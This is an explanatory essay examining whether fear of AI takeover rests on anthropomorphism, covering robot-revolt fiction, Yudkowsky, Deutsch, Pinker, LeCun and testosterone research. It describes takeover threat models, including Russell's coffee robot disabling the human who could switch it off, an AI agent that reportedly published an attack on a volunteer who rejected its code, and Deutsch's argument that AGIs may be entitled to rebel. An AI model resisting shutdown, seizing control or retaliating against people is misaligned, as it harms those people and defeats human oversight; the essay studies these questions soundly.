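# Does the fear of robot takeover rest on human traits read into machines?

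## What the objection claims and how it can be tested

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems, for whatever reason, gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Many people take the prospect seriously. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 48 per cent of American adults agreed that AI was a likely cause of human extinction.

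A common objection to the fear of robot takeover is that it reads human traits into machines. In stories of robot revolt, the machine grows up and comes to resent its makers, or something like hormones gives it a taste for dominance, or it lacks the conscience that restrains most people. Humans owe these traits to evolution and childhood, and a computer program has been through neither. Sceptics conclude that anyone who fears a takeover is imagining the machine as a person. This mistake is usually called anthropomorphism. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the word broadly, for any attribution of human-like properties to non-human things. As an accusation, it has the narrower sense of attributing human traits, here human motives, to something without sufficient evidence that it has them.

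### The stories behind the fear

Stories of made things that turn on their makers are far older than computers. The golem of Jewish legend, a figure of river clay brought to life by magic, rebels, as does the creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818). The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.* (1920), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek in which a factory sells artificial workers who rise up and wipe out humanity. In the scene that Popular Science's *Robots Are Evil* picks out as the most telling, the besieged humans try to work out what went wrong. Dr Gall, a company scientist, blames himself because he altered the robots' character to make them more like people, and "now they hate us". Busman, the commercial director, thinks the firm simply made too many of them. The play that founded the genre thus explains the revolt both by human motives and by numbers and momentum. Popular Science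 reads the play as an allegory of class, with robots standing in for workers. If that is right, the robots' resentment is human because Čapek was writing about humans, which supports the sceptics, at least about the fiction.

In 1947 the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov called the expectation that robots will revolt the "Frankenstein complex". His own robots had built-in safeguards, which he considered ordinary engineering. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for a London think tank, quotes him comparing these safeguards to the handles on hammers and to devices that cut power when current leaks, which people use without supposing that the tools are malicious.

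### Three claims in one objection

The objection usually mixes three claims that need different evidence. The *origin claim* is that the fear comes from the way people interpret other people. The *premise claim* is that the argument for fearing takeover works only if machines have some human trait. The *outcome claim* is that takeover will not happen.

Psychologists have given the origin claim decent support. Freire and colleagues review the theory that humans detect agents too readily because mistaking a predator for a wind-blown bush could kill our ancestors, while the opposite mistake did them little harm. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) draws on an account by Epley and colleagues in which people, largely without choosing to, reason about unfamiliar things from the knowledge that comes most easily to mind, which is knowledge about people.

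In Gulf News' *The real reason we're afraid of robots*, Iris Berent, a psychologist at Northeastern University, uses such findings to build a full explanation of the takeover story. She argues that people intuitively sort the world into objects, which move when something pushes them, and agents, which move because of what they think and want. A thinking artefact fits neither group. Rather than accept that matter can think, people credit the artefact with an immaterial mind, and because they find this mixture frightening, they see the artefact as menacing. Berent concedes that none of this proves a robot rebellion impossible. She calls the doomsday scenarios "nowhere in sight", but on separate grounds, such as Siri's inability to list restaurants that are not McDonald's. That evidence is now badly out of date, but her psychological explanation never depended on it and has not dated.

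Other versions of the origin claim are harder to check. Popular Science's *Things That Go Beep-Boop In the Night* describes a paper by University of Bolton researchers, who suggest that humanoid figures unsettle viewers because viewers perceive them as psychopaths, which again traces the fear to a missing conscience. *Between Fear and Desire, the Monster Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) holds that the fear of rogue AI is often a fear of humanity's own destructive capabilities, which is more an interpretation than a finding.

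Pauketat and colleagues ran a more direct test. They asked American adults to read about Corion, an invented smart assistant, and then rate how harmful AI in general might be. Some read that Corion was autonomous, and that it switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room and decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing its calculations. Some read that it was sentient and felt intense pleasure at the breeze. The autonomous description raised the harm ratings in all three experiments that varied autonomy, while the sentient description raised them in only one experiment out of three. The effects were small, about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, and in the largest, with 1,451 people, autonomy accounted for roughly 0.3 per cent of the variation. So the way people picture a machine's mind does affect their fear a little, and autonomy affects it more reliably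 than sentience. The two effects are hard to separate, though, because the autonomous Corion was described as having "inner goals and motivations", and participants who read about it also credited it with more feeling.

Even if the origin claim is entirely correct, someone still has to examine the machines to find out whether they are dangerous. Suppose a villager fears the dam above his house because his grandmother told him that the river takes revenge on anyone who holds it back. Her story fully explains his fear, but only an inspection of the dam can show whether the concrete is sound. Rejecting a claim solely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. According to *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in the handbook *Bad Arguments*, a claim's origin may be informative without settling whether the claim is true.

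*Robots Are Evil* comes close to the fallacy. It belittles Stephen Hawking's 2014 warning about AI by saying that the release of a science-fiction film, *Transcendence*, prompted it. Its complaint that Hawking presented no evidence that killer AI was on the way is fairer, and would count against him even if the film had never existed.

The origin of a belief sometimes matters. What philosophers call debunking arguments aim to undermine a belief by exposing its historical or psychological sources. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) uses smoking to show where they fail. The Nazis campaigned against smoking, but that history makes no difference because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful. Someone who fears AI only because a humanoid face unsettles them has no such evidence, so Berent's psychological account should matter a good deal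 to them. Much of the public alarm is probably like this, but a written argument is different because anyone can check its premises.

The premise claim is about those premises. If the villager now argues that the dam will break because the river is vengeful, his argument fails because rivers are not vengeful, but the dam may still have a crack. In the same way, if every argument for takeover relied on resentment, and machines could not resent, then every such argument would fail and the fear would lose its support. That would be a large victory for the sceptics, but it would not prove that we are safe, since a conclusion can be true even when the reasoning for it is bad.

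The outcome claim can also be true for reasons unrelated to human traits. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects several such arguments, including that superintelligent machines may be centuries away and that catastrophe may depend on a long series of conditions, any one of which could fail. The paper rejects these arguments, but whether they are right does not depend on whether the fear of takeover is anthropomorphic.

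The premise claim therefore deserves most of the effort, and here many of the people who worry about AI agree with the sceptics about the films. Eden, who wants policy makers to take the risk seriously, reports that in nearly all informed accounts the malevolent robot is an anthropomorphic fantasy and the danger lies in indifference. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, Eden observes, and hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without intending to. Indifference requires no resentment or lust for power. But the comparison does not fully answer the objection, because farmers and hunters want things. Something has to make an indifferent machine act, and a sceptic can fairly ask whether "it has a goal" is one more human trait read into the machine.

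### Goals without feelings

The answer depends on what "goal" means. Behaviour is goal-directed if it keeps reaching the same outcome when circumstances or obstacles change. A navigation app behaves this way when it plots a new route to the airport after a road closes or the driver misses a turn. Describing the app like this doesn't assume that it desires anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the same point with chess programs, as Freire and colleagues recount. It is often more practical to predict a program's next move by supposing that it "wants" to protect its queen than by tracing its circuits, and this assumes nothing about the program's inner life. Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance.

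Freire and colleagues caution both sides that talking about a system's intentions can be useful even if the system has none, so its usefulness is no evidence that the intentions are real. For the question of takeover, however, what matters is whether such talk correctly predicts what the system will do. A chess program can beat a player whether or not it really "wants" to win. We still need evidence that a given system behaves as if it had intentions across a wide range of obstacles, and we can get that only by putting obstacles in front of it and watching.

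A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with something else. For the app, reaching the airport is a final goal and crossing the bridge is an instrumental one. Much of the case that machines could be dangerous without human traits depends on instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, help achieve many different final goals.

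Programmers can write a goal in by hand, as they do for the app, or let training produce one. In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment by following a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. It receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make the actions that led to reward more likely. This cycle repeats, perhaps millions of times. Because the reward measures only results, if blocking a rival raises the score in a game, the program will block more often without anyone having to add a wish to dominate. Optimisation pressure is how strongly training or search selects for whatever scores well on a measure. There is little of it in a few dozen trials, but a few billion can uncover ways of scoring that the designers never imagined.

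These arguments show only that the idea of a machine with persistent, far-reaching goals doesn't include feelings. That answers the charge that the idea assumes human feelings without saying so, but it doesn't show that training produces such machines.

### What changes when machines learn from human text

Eden argued against the malevolent robot on grounds of simplicity, asking why anyone should suppose that human emotions would arise in a machine by themselves. That is a good question about a machine built from nothing, which is what most earlier writers had in mind, but language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and many AI agents, are not built that way.

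Developers make language models in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of mostly human-written text. At each point, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. If it gave the actual continuation a probability of *p*, its penalty is −log *p*, or about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average penalty. To predict well, a model has to capture all sorts of regularities in human writing, including how a jealous husband talks or what a cornered swindler does next. The training text very probably includes *R.U.R.*

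The second stage, post-training, shapes the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. Developers show it examples of good answers, reward replies that people prefer, and often use reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing code that passes a test. The result can be seen as a persona, a character with typical traits and motives that the model has learned to produce and may act out. Post-training favours a helpful persona, but the pretrained model has already learned many others.

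These machines can therefore acquire human traits without having a childhood or hormones. Freire and colleagues stress that language models learn from the traces of human life without taking part in it, and that a model's fluent talk of feelings doesn't prove it has them. They cite Shanahan and colleagues' suggestion that such talk is best understood as role-play. That seems a sensible way to describe a conversation, but it is less reassuring when an agent has access to real accounts, because a threat it sends while playing a role still reaches the recipient.

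A sceptic can no longer say flatly that machines do not share human motives, because a model may reproduce the behaviour that goes with them. Language models also pose a difficulty for those who argue that danger needs no human trait. When a model resists an instruction, it may be repeating something from a novel, which would make the episode poor evidence for a drive that would arise in any goal-directed system. Agents that learned from reinforcement alone, with no human examples, are useful here because imitation cannot explain what they do.

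### Four questions for each case

The premise claim is too general to test all at once, because "the argument for takeover" is several arguments and the evidence ranges from thought experiments to real break-ins. Four questions make it testable case by case.

1. Which human trait do sceptics say has been read into the machine? Resentment is a different charge from a drive to dominate, which is the one that the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun press, and an answer to one may be no answer to the other.
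2. Does the argument still run without the trait? The way to find out is to write the steps down, strike out the trait, and see whether the conclusion still follows.
3. What mechanism takes the trait's place? "It just would" is not a mechanism. Reward during training is one, and so is a persona learned from text.
4. What has anyone observed? A theorem shows what follows from its assumptions, and an experiment shows what one system did in one set-up, sometimes a very artificial one.

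The play *R.U.R.* is a convenient place to try the test. The alleged trait is hatred, and Dr Gall's account of the revolt makes no sense without it. Busman explains the same catastrophe by overproduction, without any hatred. Because *R.U.R.* is fiction, it provides no observations.

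## The machine that grows up and rebels

Čapek's robots leave the factory as adults, but in another version of the story the machine starts as a child. Its makers raise it, it outgrows them, and it turns on them as a teenager turns on its parents. Sceptics object that this gives the machine a human life cycle, including the resentment. But the comparison between learning machines and children is older than most of the films, and it did not originally involve rebellion.

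### From the child machine to *Mind Children*

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed a "child machine" to save labour. He estimated that programming an imitation of an adult mind by hand would take about sixty people fifty years, provided they threw nothing away. He thought it would be quicker to write a simple program resembling a child's mind and then educate it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If the first child machine learned badly, the experimenter would change the design and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

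Turing's teaching method, which used reward and punishment signals, was an early form of reinforcement learning. He pointed out that his definitions of these signals do not assume that the machine has feelings. He also expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside the pupil. His comparison of the machine to a child therefore covers learning and the teacher's ignorance, but not growing up. He did mention that other children would make fun of the machine at school, but as one of several practical difficulties.

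The roboticist Hans Moravec took the comparison further in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that the machines of his day needed parental care like any newborn, but that within a century they would mature into something as complex as ourselves, and later into something beyond us. In his account, the human race is "usurped by its own artificial progeny" through competition, with no resentment on either side. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can carry on without human bodies, and our genes lose an evolutionary race. In a 1995 interview archived by Elon University, he expected machine intelligence to eliminate humans gently and remember them kindly. People who did not want to be eliminated would still call that a takeover, even without hostility from the machines.

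Moravec describes something closer to growing up in *The Universal Robot* (1991), where he predicts that robot slaves will make more and more decisions for themselves and so "slowly develop a volition and purposes of their own". But making more decisions doesn't necessarily produce new purposes. A navigation app makes thousands of decisions a day without acquiring any purpose beyond getting drivers to their destinations. Practice alone wouldn't explain why a maturing machine came to want something new. In teenagers, biology explains much of that change.

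### What adolescence consists of

Psychologists often explain teenage recklessness with the dual-systems model. *Expanding understanding of adolescent neural sensitivity to peers* describes a reward-driven brain system that develops early and a self-control system, in the prefrontal cortex, that develops late. For some years, teenagers therefore pursue rewards without the self-control to stop. *Are neural and behavioural measures of cognitive control* reports that the frontal networks mature in early adulthood, but adds that teenagers differ too much for age to be the full explanation.

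*The Effect of Pubertal Status on Self‐Regulation of Behavior and Executive Functions* reviews the standard models, in which rising sex hormones act on the brain's reward regions, so that reward-seeking peaks in mid-adolescence and fades as those regions respond less. The evidence for hormonal effects is weaker than many people believe. In *A Longitudinal Study of Multidimensional Prosocial Behavior During Adolescence*, teenagers who were further into puberty took more risks, but the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for age. They also found links between risk-taking and both testosterone and oestradiol in girls, but these did not meet a stricter statistical threshold, and they found none in boys.

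Teenagers also want to run their own lives, and they care a lot about their standing with other teenagers. They take more risks when peers are around, an effect researchers study with a driving game played in a brain scanner. The story of the machine that grows up and rebels draws on these traits, though they don't quite amount to rebellion against parents.

Training has no counterpart to the hormones that change what people find rewarding at puberty. Developers can and do change the reward between stages of training, but they choose the change and can test the result.

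Uneven maturation is a better parallel between teenagers and machines. A model can become very good at raising its score before its developers have trained it to respect limits, which looks a little like the lag in a teenager's self-control. However, a teenager's self-control usually catches up on its own. Training doesn't guarantee the same for a machine, so it would be a mistake for developers to wait for the problem to pass, as parents are usually told to do.

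In the best-known recent use of the word "adolescence" in this field, the adolescent is humanity. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that humanity is about to receive enormous power without the maturity to wield it. He took the title from a scene in the film *Contact*, in which a scientist says she would ask aliens how they survived their own "technological adolescence". The UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* compares humanity to a teenager with the keys to a supercar. Amodei's title is therefore not evidence that people who build AI imagine the machine as a moody teenager.

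Young people seek autonomy and push against their parents as part of preparing to live without them. A program has no such need to prepare for leaving home, so if an AI agent escapes its developers' supervision, there must be another explanation, such as a reward that was easier to get unsupervised. Status among peers also has no obvious counterpart when training scores a model on its tasks and the model can't gain rank among other models.

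### A punch in the nose

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) wrote one of the most thorough attacks on the rebellion story, although he feared AI himself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he wrote that the future of humanity depended on whether advanced AI turned out benevolent, and spent a chapter arguing that Hollywood had taught people to worry about the wrong things.

His main example is a person who punches an AI in the nose. A human victim's adrenaline would surge and his fists would close before he had thought about it. The AI has no such reflex and must work out a response from the chain of causes. Some motive gives the attacker the goal of damaging the AI. She decides on a punch and aims it, her fist travels, the AI's nose is in the way, and damage follows. To prevent a second punch, the AI has to break this chain somewhere.

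A very young AI that has been punched in the nose looks at the chain of causes behind the punch and picks the link it can most easily control, the position of its nose. It decides not to stand there next time. A more experienced AI knows that people aim, so the fist would follow it. It looks further back along the chain and asks the attacker whether the punch was necessary for some reason, and whether it should punch itself every so often. After a programmer explains that punches in the nose do no good, the AI sincerely asks the attacker to change her goals so that she no longer wants to punch it.

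The AI has not considered punching back, because a second punch by itself would only damage a human, and the AI has no reason to want that. Yudkowsky compares punching back to changing your shirt when the fire alarm goes off. To think of retaliating, the AI would have to realise that the attacker meant to do damage. It would also have to understand that she was attacking *it*, which is harder than it sounds. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that controls a city's traffic and needs at least 512 gigabytes of memory to model congestion. Someone who hates the AI removes one gigabyte. The AI can detect that its modelling has suffered, but it has no reason to suppose that the target was "the AI" rather than the memory or the city's traffic.

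Next it needs the idea of an opponent, which it might get from chess, and a strategy such as tit for tat, in which a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It also has to know that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back, or the punch would achieve nothing. Finally, it has to decide whether the benefit is worth the trouble while a crowd shouts for its destruction. People skip all these steps because natural selection gave them the reflex.

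Yudkowsky had often heard the objection that a clever AI would see that retaliation is useful and give itself the instinct. He answers that the instinct would make the AI faster by perhaps a hundredth of one per cent, or at most about one per cent, and would sometimes make it retaliate when doing so harmed its other goals. He argues that the AI would do better to treat retaliation as an instrumental goal and retaliate only when that helped.

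If the AI really starts from nothing, this argument rules out a machine that attacks out of resentment, but not one that attacks because it calculates that it would gain from doing so. Whether a punch would benefit the AI depends on circumstances. Yudkowsky's main reason for thinking it wouldn't is the angry crowd, which deters the AI only while the crowd can still destroy it. He similarly concedes that an AI with no affection for people has a reason to stay friendly with them only until it is able to wipe them out.

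He criticizes the general idea of machine rebellion just as strongly. Humans resent exploitation and low rank because their ancestors competed for food and mates in tribes with chiefs. An AI might do things that people would call hostile, he writes, but without the "hidden, burning resentment" that the word "rebellion" suggests. He also rejects the idea that training only suppresses a natural selfishness, which will emerge once the machine is strong enough. In his view, evolution added selfishness to minds, so a mind built without selfishness has none to suppress. This challenges the central assumption of the adolescent story, that a true self waits beneath the parents' rules.

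### Running over pedestrians

Yudkowsky returns to the traffic controller in a footnote, with a more worrying lesson. If its final goals were to reduce congestion and get people to places on time, and its programmers had given it no wider concern for human welfare, it might start running over pedestrians to speed things up. He stresses that this would be an ordinary traffic controller to which "it has never occurred that running over pedestrians is bad", not a fanatic that ranks traffic above human life.

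The harm in this story comes from a goal that omits something people care about, not from hostility. But the controller is imaginary, and the deaths it causes are an accident rather than a takeover. Engineers would presumably shut it down after the first death, so to take over it would also have to stop them. Yudkowsky's example of the missing memory suggests a reason it might try, although he used the example for another purpose. A machine that needs 512 gigabytes of memory to do its job has a reason to keep people away from that memory, whether or not it understands hatred. Whether real systems act on such reasons is a question for experiments.

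Another footnote is even more relevant today. Yudkowsky's young AI works everything out from scratch, but he allowed that a fairly stupid AI might retrieve "punch back" from its memories of human literature. He thought such an AI would be dangerous because it would have little sense of which response suited the situation. It might instead try to strangle the attacker, or burst into tears and accuse the attacker of not loving it any more.

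In 2001 this was an exception to the argument. For language models, which are pretrained on human writing, it is closer to the normal case. Turing had seen that rewards and punishments carry very little information, and that a child machine would also need "unemotional" channels, such as language. Developers have since trained models on vast amounts of text, and a great deal of it is about people retaliating.

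In February 2026, according to Mawyer in *AI Doesn't Need to Hate Us to Turn on Us*, a volunteer on the software project Matplotlib rejected some code from an AI agent, and the agent published a blog post accusing him of bias and hypocrisy. Mawyer thinks the agent was following a pattern from human quarrels online. That is plausible, but it is a commentator's guess, and whoever set the agent running may have influenced the post. If Mawyer is right, the agent retaliated without anger and without any of the reasoning that Yudkowsky thought it would need.

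### Servants without needs

In *Machines That Think Are In The Movies*, the AI researcher Roger Schank (2015) used household robots to argue against the fear of rebellion. He wrote that nobody need worry about a robot servant chatting up other robot servants and forming a union, and that nobody would have a reason to build a servant that could. Human servants are sometimes difficult, he argued, because they have human needs, which computers don't have.

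Schank is right that a robot that never tires and wants no wages has no grievance to organise around, but robots could coordinate without one. Two machines cleaning the same building might exchange messages because doing so got the floors done sooner. His point about what people would choose to build assumes that a machine has only the abilities someone decided to give it. That was already doubtful when Turing described a machine whose teacher cannot see what happens inside it. Schank also relied on the weakness of the technology at the time. IBM's quiz program Watson had failed to identify a gymnast's missing leg as an oddity, a question that today's language models easily answer correctly.

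### If the machine is a person

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch (2019) accepts the comparison with a child, at least for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine that can think as humans do. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that thinking means creating explanations by guessing and then criticising the guesses. In his view, any brain or computer that thinks must do this in fundamentally the same way, so ideas such as culture, disobedience and morality apply to all of them, and he calls them all people.

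On this view, goals are ideas like any others, which a thinker invents and revises. Unlike a chess engine, an AGI could decide halfway through a game that it would rather reach an amusing position than win, or it could refuse to play. Deutsch concludes that nobody will produce an AGI by fixing an objective and training a program to meet it, and that making one is "much more akin to raising a child". He thinks building an AGI that could not help playing chess would be as immoral as raising a child who could not choose his own path in life. Such an AGI would be "morally entitled to rebel", and Deutsch expects that sooner or later some would. His remedy is to give AGIs full "human" rights and membership of the culture. The summary of *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a talk Deutsch recorded with Siskin, equates shackling an AGI's thinking with slavery.

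A discussion on the blog of the mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2022) includes the objection to this kind of argument that, if shaping a mind's values enslaves it, then parents who successfully raise their children to share their values have enslaved them too. Deutsch can answer that he wants AGIs to join the culture and objects only to removing their ability to question it. But teaching values is hard to distinguish from removing that ability even with children, and harder with a machine whose makers choose its starting state.

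If Deutsch is right, AGIs would be people, and it would not be anthropomorphism to treat them as such. They could rebel, and might be justified in doing so, which is a problem for sceptics who rely on machines having no human traits. But Deutsch doesn't share the fear of takeover, and compares worries about rogue AGIs to the old worries about rebellious youths. He accepts that some AGIs will be criminals, but sees no reason why AGIs brought up among decent citizens should generally become enemies of civilisation. He also argues that forcing a mind into a single obsession makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties, so a brilliant machine with one fixed aim would undermine its own efforts. This conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal.

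The disagreement is about how capable a system can become without choosing its own goals. Deutsch wrote in 2019 that all progress in AI had come from narrowing what programs could consider, as with chess engines. Language models don't fit that description well, because they became capable by learning from an enormous range of text. Deutsch has not changed his mind about what they lack. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he maintains that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, and contrasts it with turning prompts into output.

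That may well be the right test of whether a machine is a person, but a machine can fail it and still be dangerous. Deutsch distinguishes present-day AI from AGI and says that "oppressing" Siri does it no harm. Like Siri, the traffic controller has no rights to demand and no upbringing that could go wrong, but it could still run people over.

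## Hormones and the drive to dominate

Sceptics also argue that the takeover story wrongly assumes machines would have a human desire for rank and power. A machine could have this desire without a childhood or a grievance, so the arguments against the rebellious teenager do not rule it out. The argument against it has five steps.

1. Intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching goals.
2. Intelligence does not supply the goals.
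3. Humans wish to dominate because natural selection put that wish into certain primates.
4. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
5. So an AI will not wish to dominate anyone unless somebody builds the wish in.

Many sceptics go on to conclude that no takeover will happen. To reach that conclusion, they must also assume that only a machine that wants to dominate would try to take control.

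### Alpha males, elephants and orangutans

Whitby made an early version of this argument in *The supposed inevitability of robot domination* (2000), in reply to Kevin Warwick, an engineer who had predicted that machines would rule people because they would be more intelligent. Whitby objected that the most intelligent people have never ruled human societies. He also argued that ruling people would take robots a great deal of effort, not least to learn enough about the world, so anyone who predicts it has to explain what would motivate them. He suspected that writers who skipped this question had projected human motives onto machines without noticing. He accepted that robot domination was possible in principle, but thought it neither probable nor inevitable.

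The psychologist Steven Pinker made the charge of projection more bluntly in a 2015 answer for the website Edge, quoted in *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016). He complained that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, repeated the complaint and Pinker's suggestion that AI might just as well develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. Taken literally, this suggestion also projects a human psychology onto AI, since there is no more reason to expect a program to think like a woman than like a man.

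Pinker (2019) argues in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that because natural selection is a competition, reasoning in human brains comes together with goals such as beating rivals and piling up resources. In his view, people who expect a computer to have the same goals have mistaken a circuit in the limbic system, a part of the brain involved in emotion, for the nature of intelligence.

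In the same year, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that intelligence no more produces a drive for domination than horns do. We connect the two, they wrote, because our ancestors were often violent primates among whom the clever ones rose in rank. If we had descended from elephants, we might connect intelligence with cooperation instead, since female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. The males of both species do fight over females, so LeCun and Zador concluded that dominance is linked to testosterone more than to intelligence. They also argued that AI never needed a survival instinct because it never had to survive. Their worries about AI were weapons, lost jobs and inequality.

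LeCun has kept to this view while expecting machines to overtake us. In a post reported in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he wrote that the drive to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence", and that people will design AI to resemble a brilliant employee with no wish to run the firm. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with Manyika, he has no doubt that machines will eventually match humans in every domain. He expects them to work like research assistants and adds that "we will still be their boss", because people use such tools to help themselves. That explains what people will want from the machines, but not how they will ensure they get it.

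Most people who fear a takeover accept the first two premises. The second is close to the orthogonality thesis. Sceptics infer from it that a brilliant machine need not want power, while those who fear a takeover infer that such a machine need not care about people. Both inferences are sound, but we can't predict from either what a given machine will do.

The elephants support the second premise well but complicate the third. Female elephants and orangutans evolved by natural selection, like us, yet on LeCun and Zador's account they lack the drive to dominate. Whether selection produces that drive therefore depends on whether dominating others helped animals survive and reproduce. For a machine, this makes what its training rewarded more important than whether it has an evolutionary past.

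### What testosterone does

These arguments mostly use testosterone as a figure of speech, but researchers can test the implied link between the hormone and aggression. In the mid-nineteenth century, the scientist Berthold removed the testes of young cockerels, and they did not develop the usual aggression. When he repeated the operation but transplanted a testis from another bird, the aggression developed normally. *Is testosterone linked to human aggression?* (Geniole, Bird and colleagues, 2020) recounts this experiment, then examines how far the link holds in people through a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many earlier ones.

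The researchers measured the link between testosterone and aggression with the correlation coefficient *r*, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one rises at a constant rate with the other. Squaring *r* gives the share of variation the two have in common. For people's ordinary testosterone levels, *r* was 0.054, so the hormone accounted for about 0.3 per cent of the differences in aggression. The correlation was 0.071 in men and effectively zero (0.002) in women. Short-term changes in testosterone, such as a rise during a competition, were somewhat more strongly related to aggression, with an *r* of 0.108 overall. In men it was 0.162, which still accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation.

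Correlations like these cannot show that testosterone causes aggression, because a fight or contest may itself raise the hormone. Experiments that give people testosterone are a better test of cause. In those experiments, Geniole and colleagues found an *r* of 0.046 between receiving testosterone and aggression, with a confidence interval that included zero.

A later meta-analysis gives the doubters less support. *Anabolic-androgenic steroid administration increases self-reported aggression in healthy males* found an effect in experiments on testosterone and related steroids, including some early trials that the 2020 analysis had left out. However, the trials had conflicting results. In a Finnish trial with 27 men, those who took a placebo reported more anger and irritability than those who took testosterone. The effect in men is probably real but small, and it may depend on the dose and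 on what the men expect.

Aggression is also different from dominance, since plenty of people rise to the top of an organisation by charm or by doing favours. Geniole and colleagues counted acts meant to harm someone, so their figures do not directly measure the wish to dominate.

"Testosterone" is therefore a poor shorthand for the human will to power. The sceptics can drop the word and keep all their premises, since natural selection could have produced the wish to dominate through brain circuits that respond only weakly to the hormone. But they should stop taking comfort from computers' lack of glands. Testosterone levels are almost useless for predicting how aggressive a man is, so knowing that a computer has none probably doesn't help us much to predict what it will do.

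### Power as a means

Two candidates might run for mayor for different reasons. One enjoys being in charge and would take any office. The other finds politics tedious but wants a bus route to the hospital, which the council keeps refusing to fund. If a drug removed the pleasure of being in charge, the first candidate would drop out, but the second would keep campaigning.

The sceptics' premises concern dominance as a final goal, something wanted for its own sake. The argument for danger concerns control as an instrumental goal, a means to some other end. This argument does not rely on machines having the primate wish to dominate, so showing that they lack it does not weaken the argument.

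The sceptics' own definition of intelligence weakens their case. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use new means to reach a goal. Taking control of money, computers or an off switch is sometimes a means to a goal, so a system that is good at finding means should be expected to find that one. A sceptic can still argue that control would rarely be the best means, or that engineers will block it, but these arguments are about circumstances and engineering, not anthropomorphism.

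Émile Torres made the same reply to Shermer in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2017). Torres says that writers on AI safety constantly warn one another against anthropomorphism, and that some fear AI precisely because its mind might be nothing like ours. Like Eden, Torres thinks the danger is that AI would be indifferent to us, and compares humanity to an ant colony that builders bulldoze to make room for houses.

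Shermer had also quoted the science writer Michael Chorost, who held that an AI without feelings could not want anything and so could not fight off human resistance. Torres answers that a bulldozer needs no feelings to wreck a city once someone has wedged the throttle open. This does not fully answer Chorost, because a runaway bulldozer will not steer around the people who come to stop it. In the same article, Torres borrows a better example from the mathematician Olle Häggström. A heat-seeking missile has no feelings either, but it turns when its target turns.

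Pinker, a prominent sceptic, agrees with Torres and against Chorost that machines can have goals without feelings. He follows the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who explained purpose as a kind of control, in which a system acts to close the gap between the current state of things and a goal state, as a thermostat does.

The weaker part of Torres's reply is the claim that greater intelligence brings greater power. Whitby had denied this on the grounds that clever people do not rule, while Torres supports it by pointing out that people can flatten anthills. Whitby was comparing members of one species, who are all fairly close in ability and need one another's help, and Torres was comparing two species whose abilities are very far apart. We can't infer from either comparison how much power a machine would have if it were only somewhat more capable than people. Pinker thinks it would have very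 little, because without human cooperation it could not build its own processors or power supply. That is a serious argument against takeover, but it concerns what a machine could do rather than what it would want.

### The robot that fetches coffee

LeCun and Zador faced the instrumental argument in public as soon as their article appeared. When LeCun shared the article online, a reader named Elliot Olds asked why he had never addressed the point that power and survival help with almost any goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long argued that AI could escape human control, and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, joined the discussion. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange.

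Russell described a very simple imaginary world in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the best policy for fetching coffee is to press the button, however small the chance that the human will interfere.

Let the coffee be worth 1, and let *p* be the probability that the human switches the robot off before it delivers. The robot's expected value is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. When *p* is 0.01, the robot compares 0.99 with 1 and presses the button. The calculation has no term for hatred, ambition or a survival instinct that somebody put in.

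Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they retaliate and might build special robots to protect themselves. If pressing the button brings a probability *q* that someone destroys the robot before it can deliver the coffee, then pressing is worth 1 − *q*, and the robot presses only when *q* is smaller than *p*. Retaliation can therefore keep such a robot harmless, but only as long as people are able to retaliate. The angry crowd in Yudkowsky's story of the punched AI has the same weakness. Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid.

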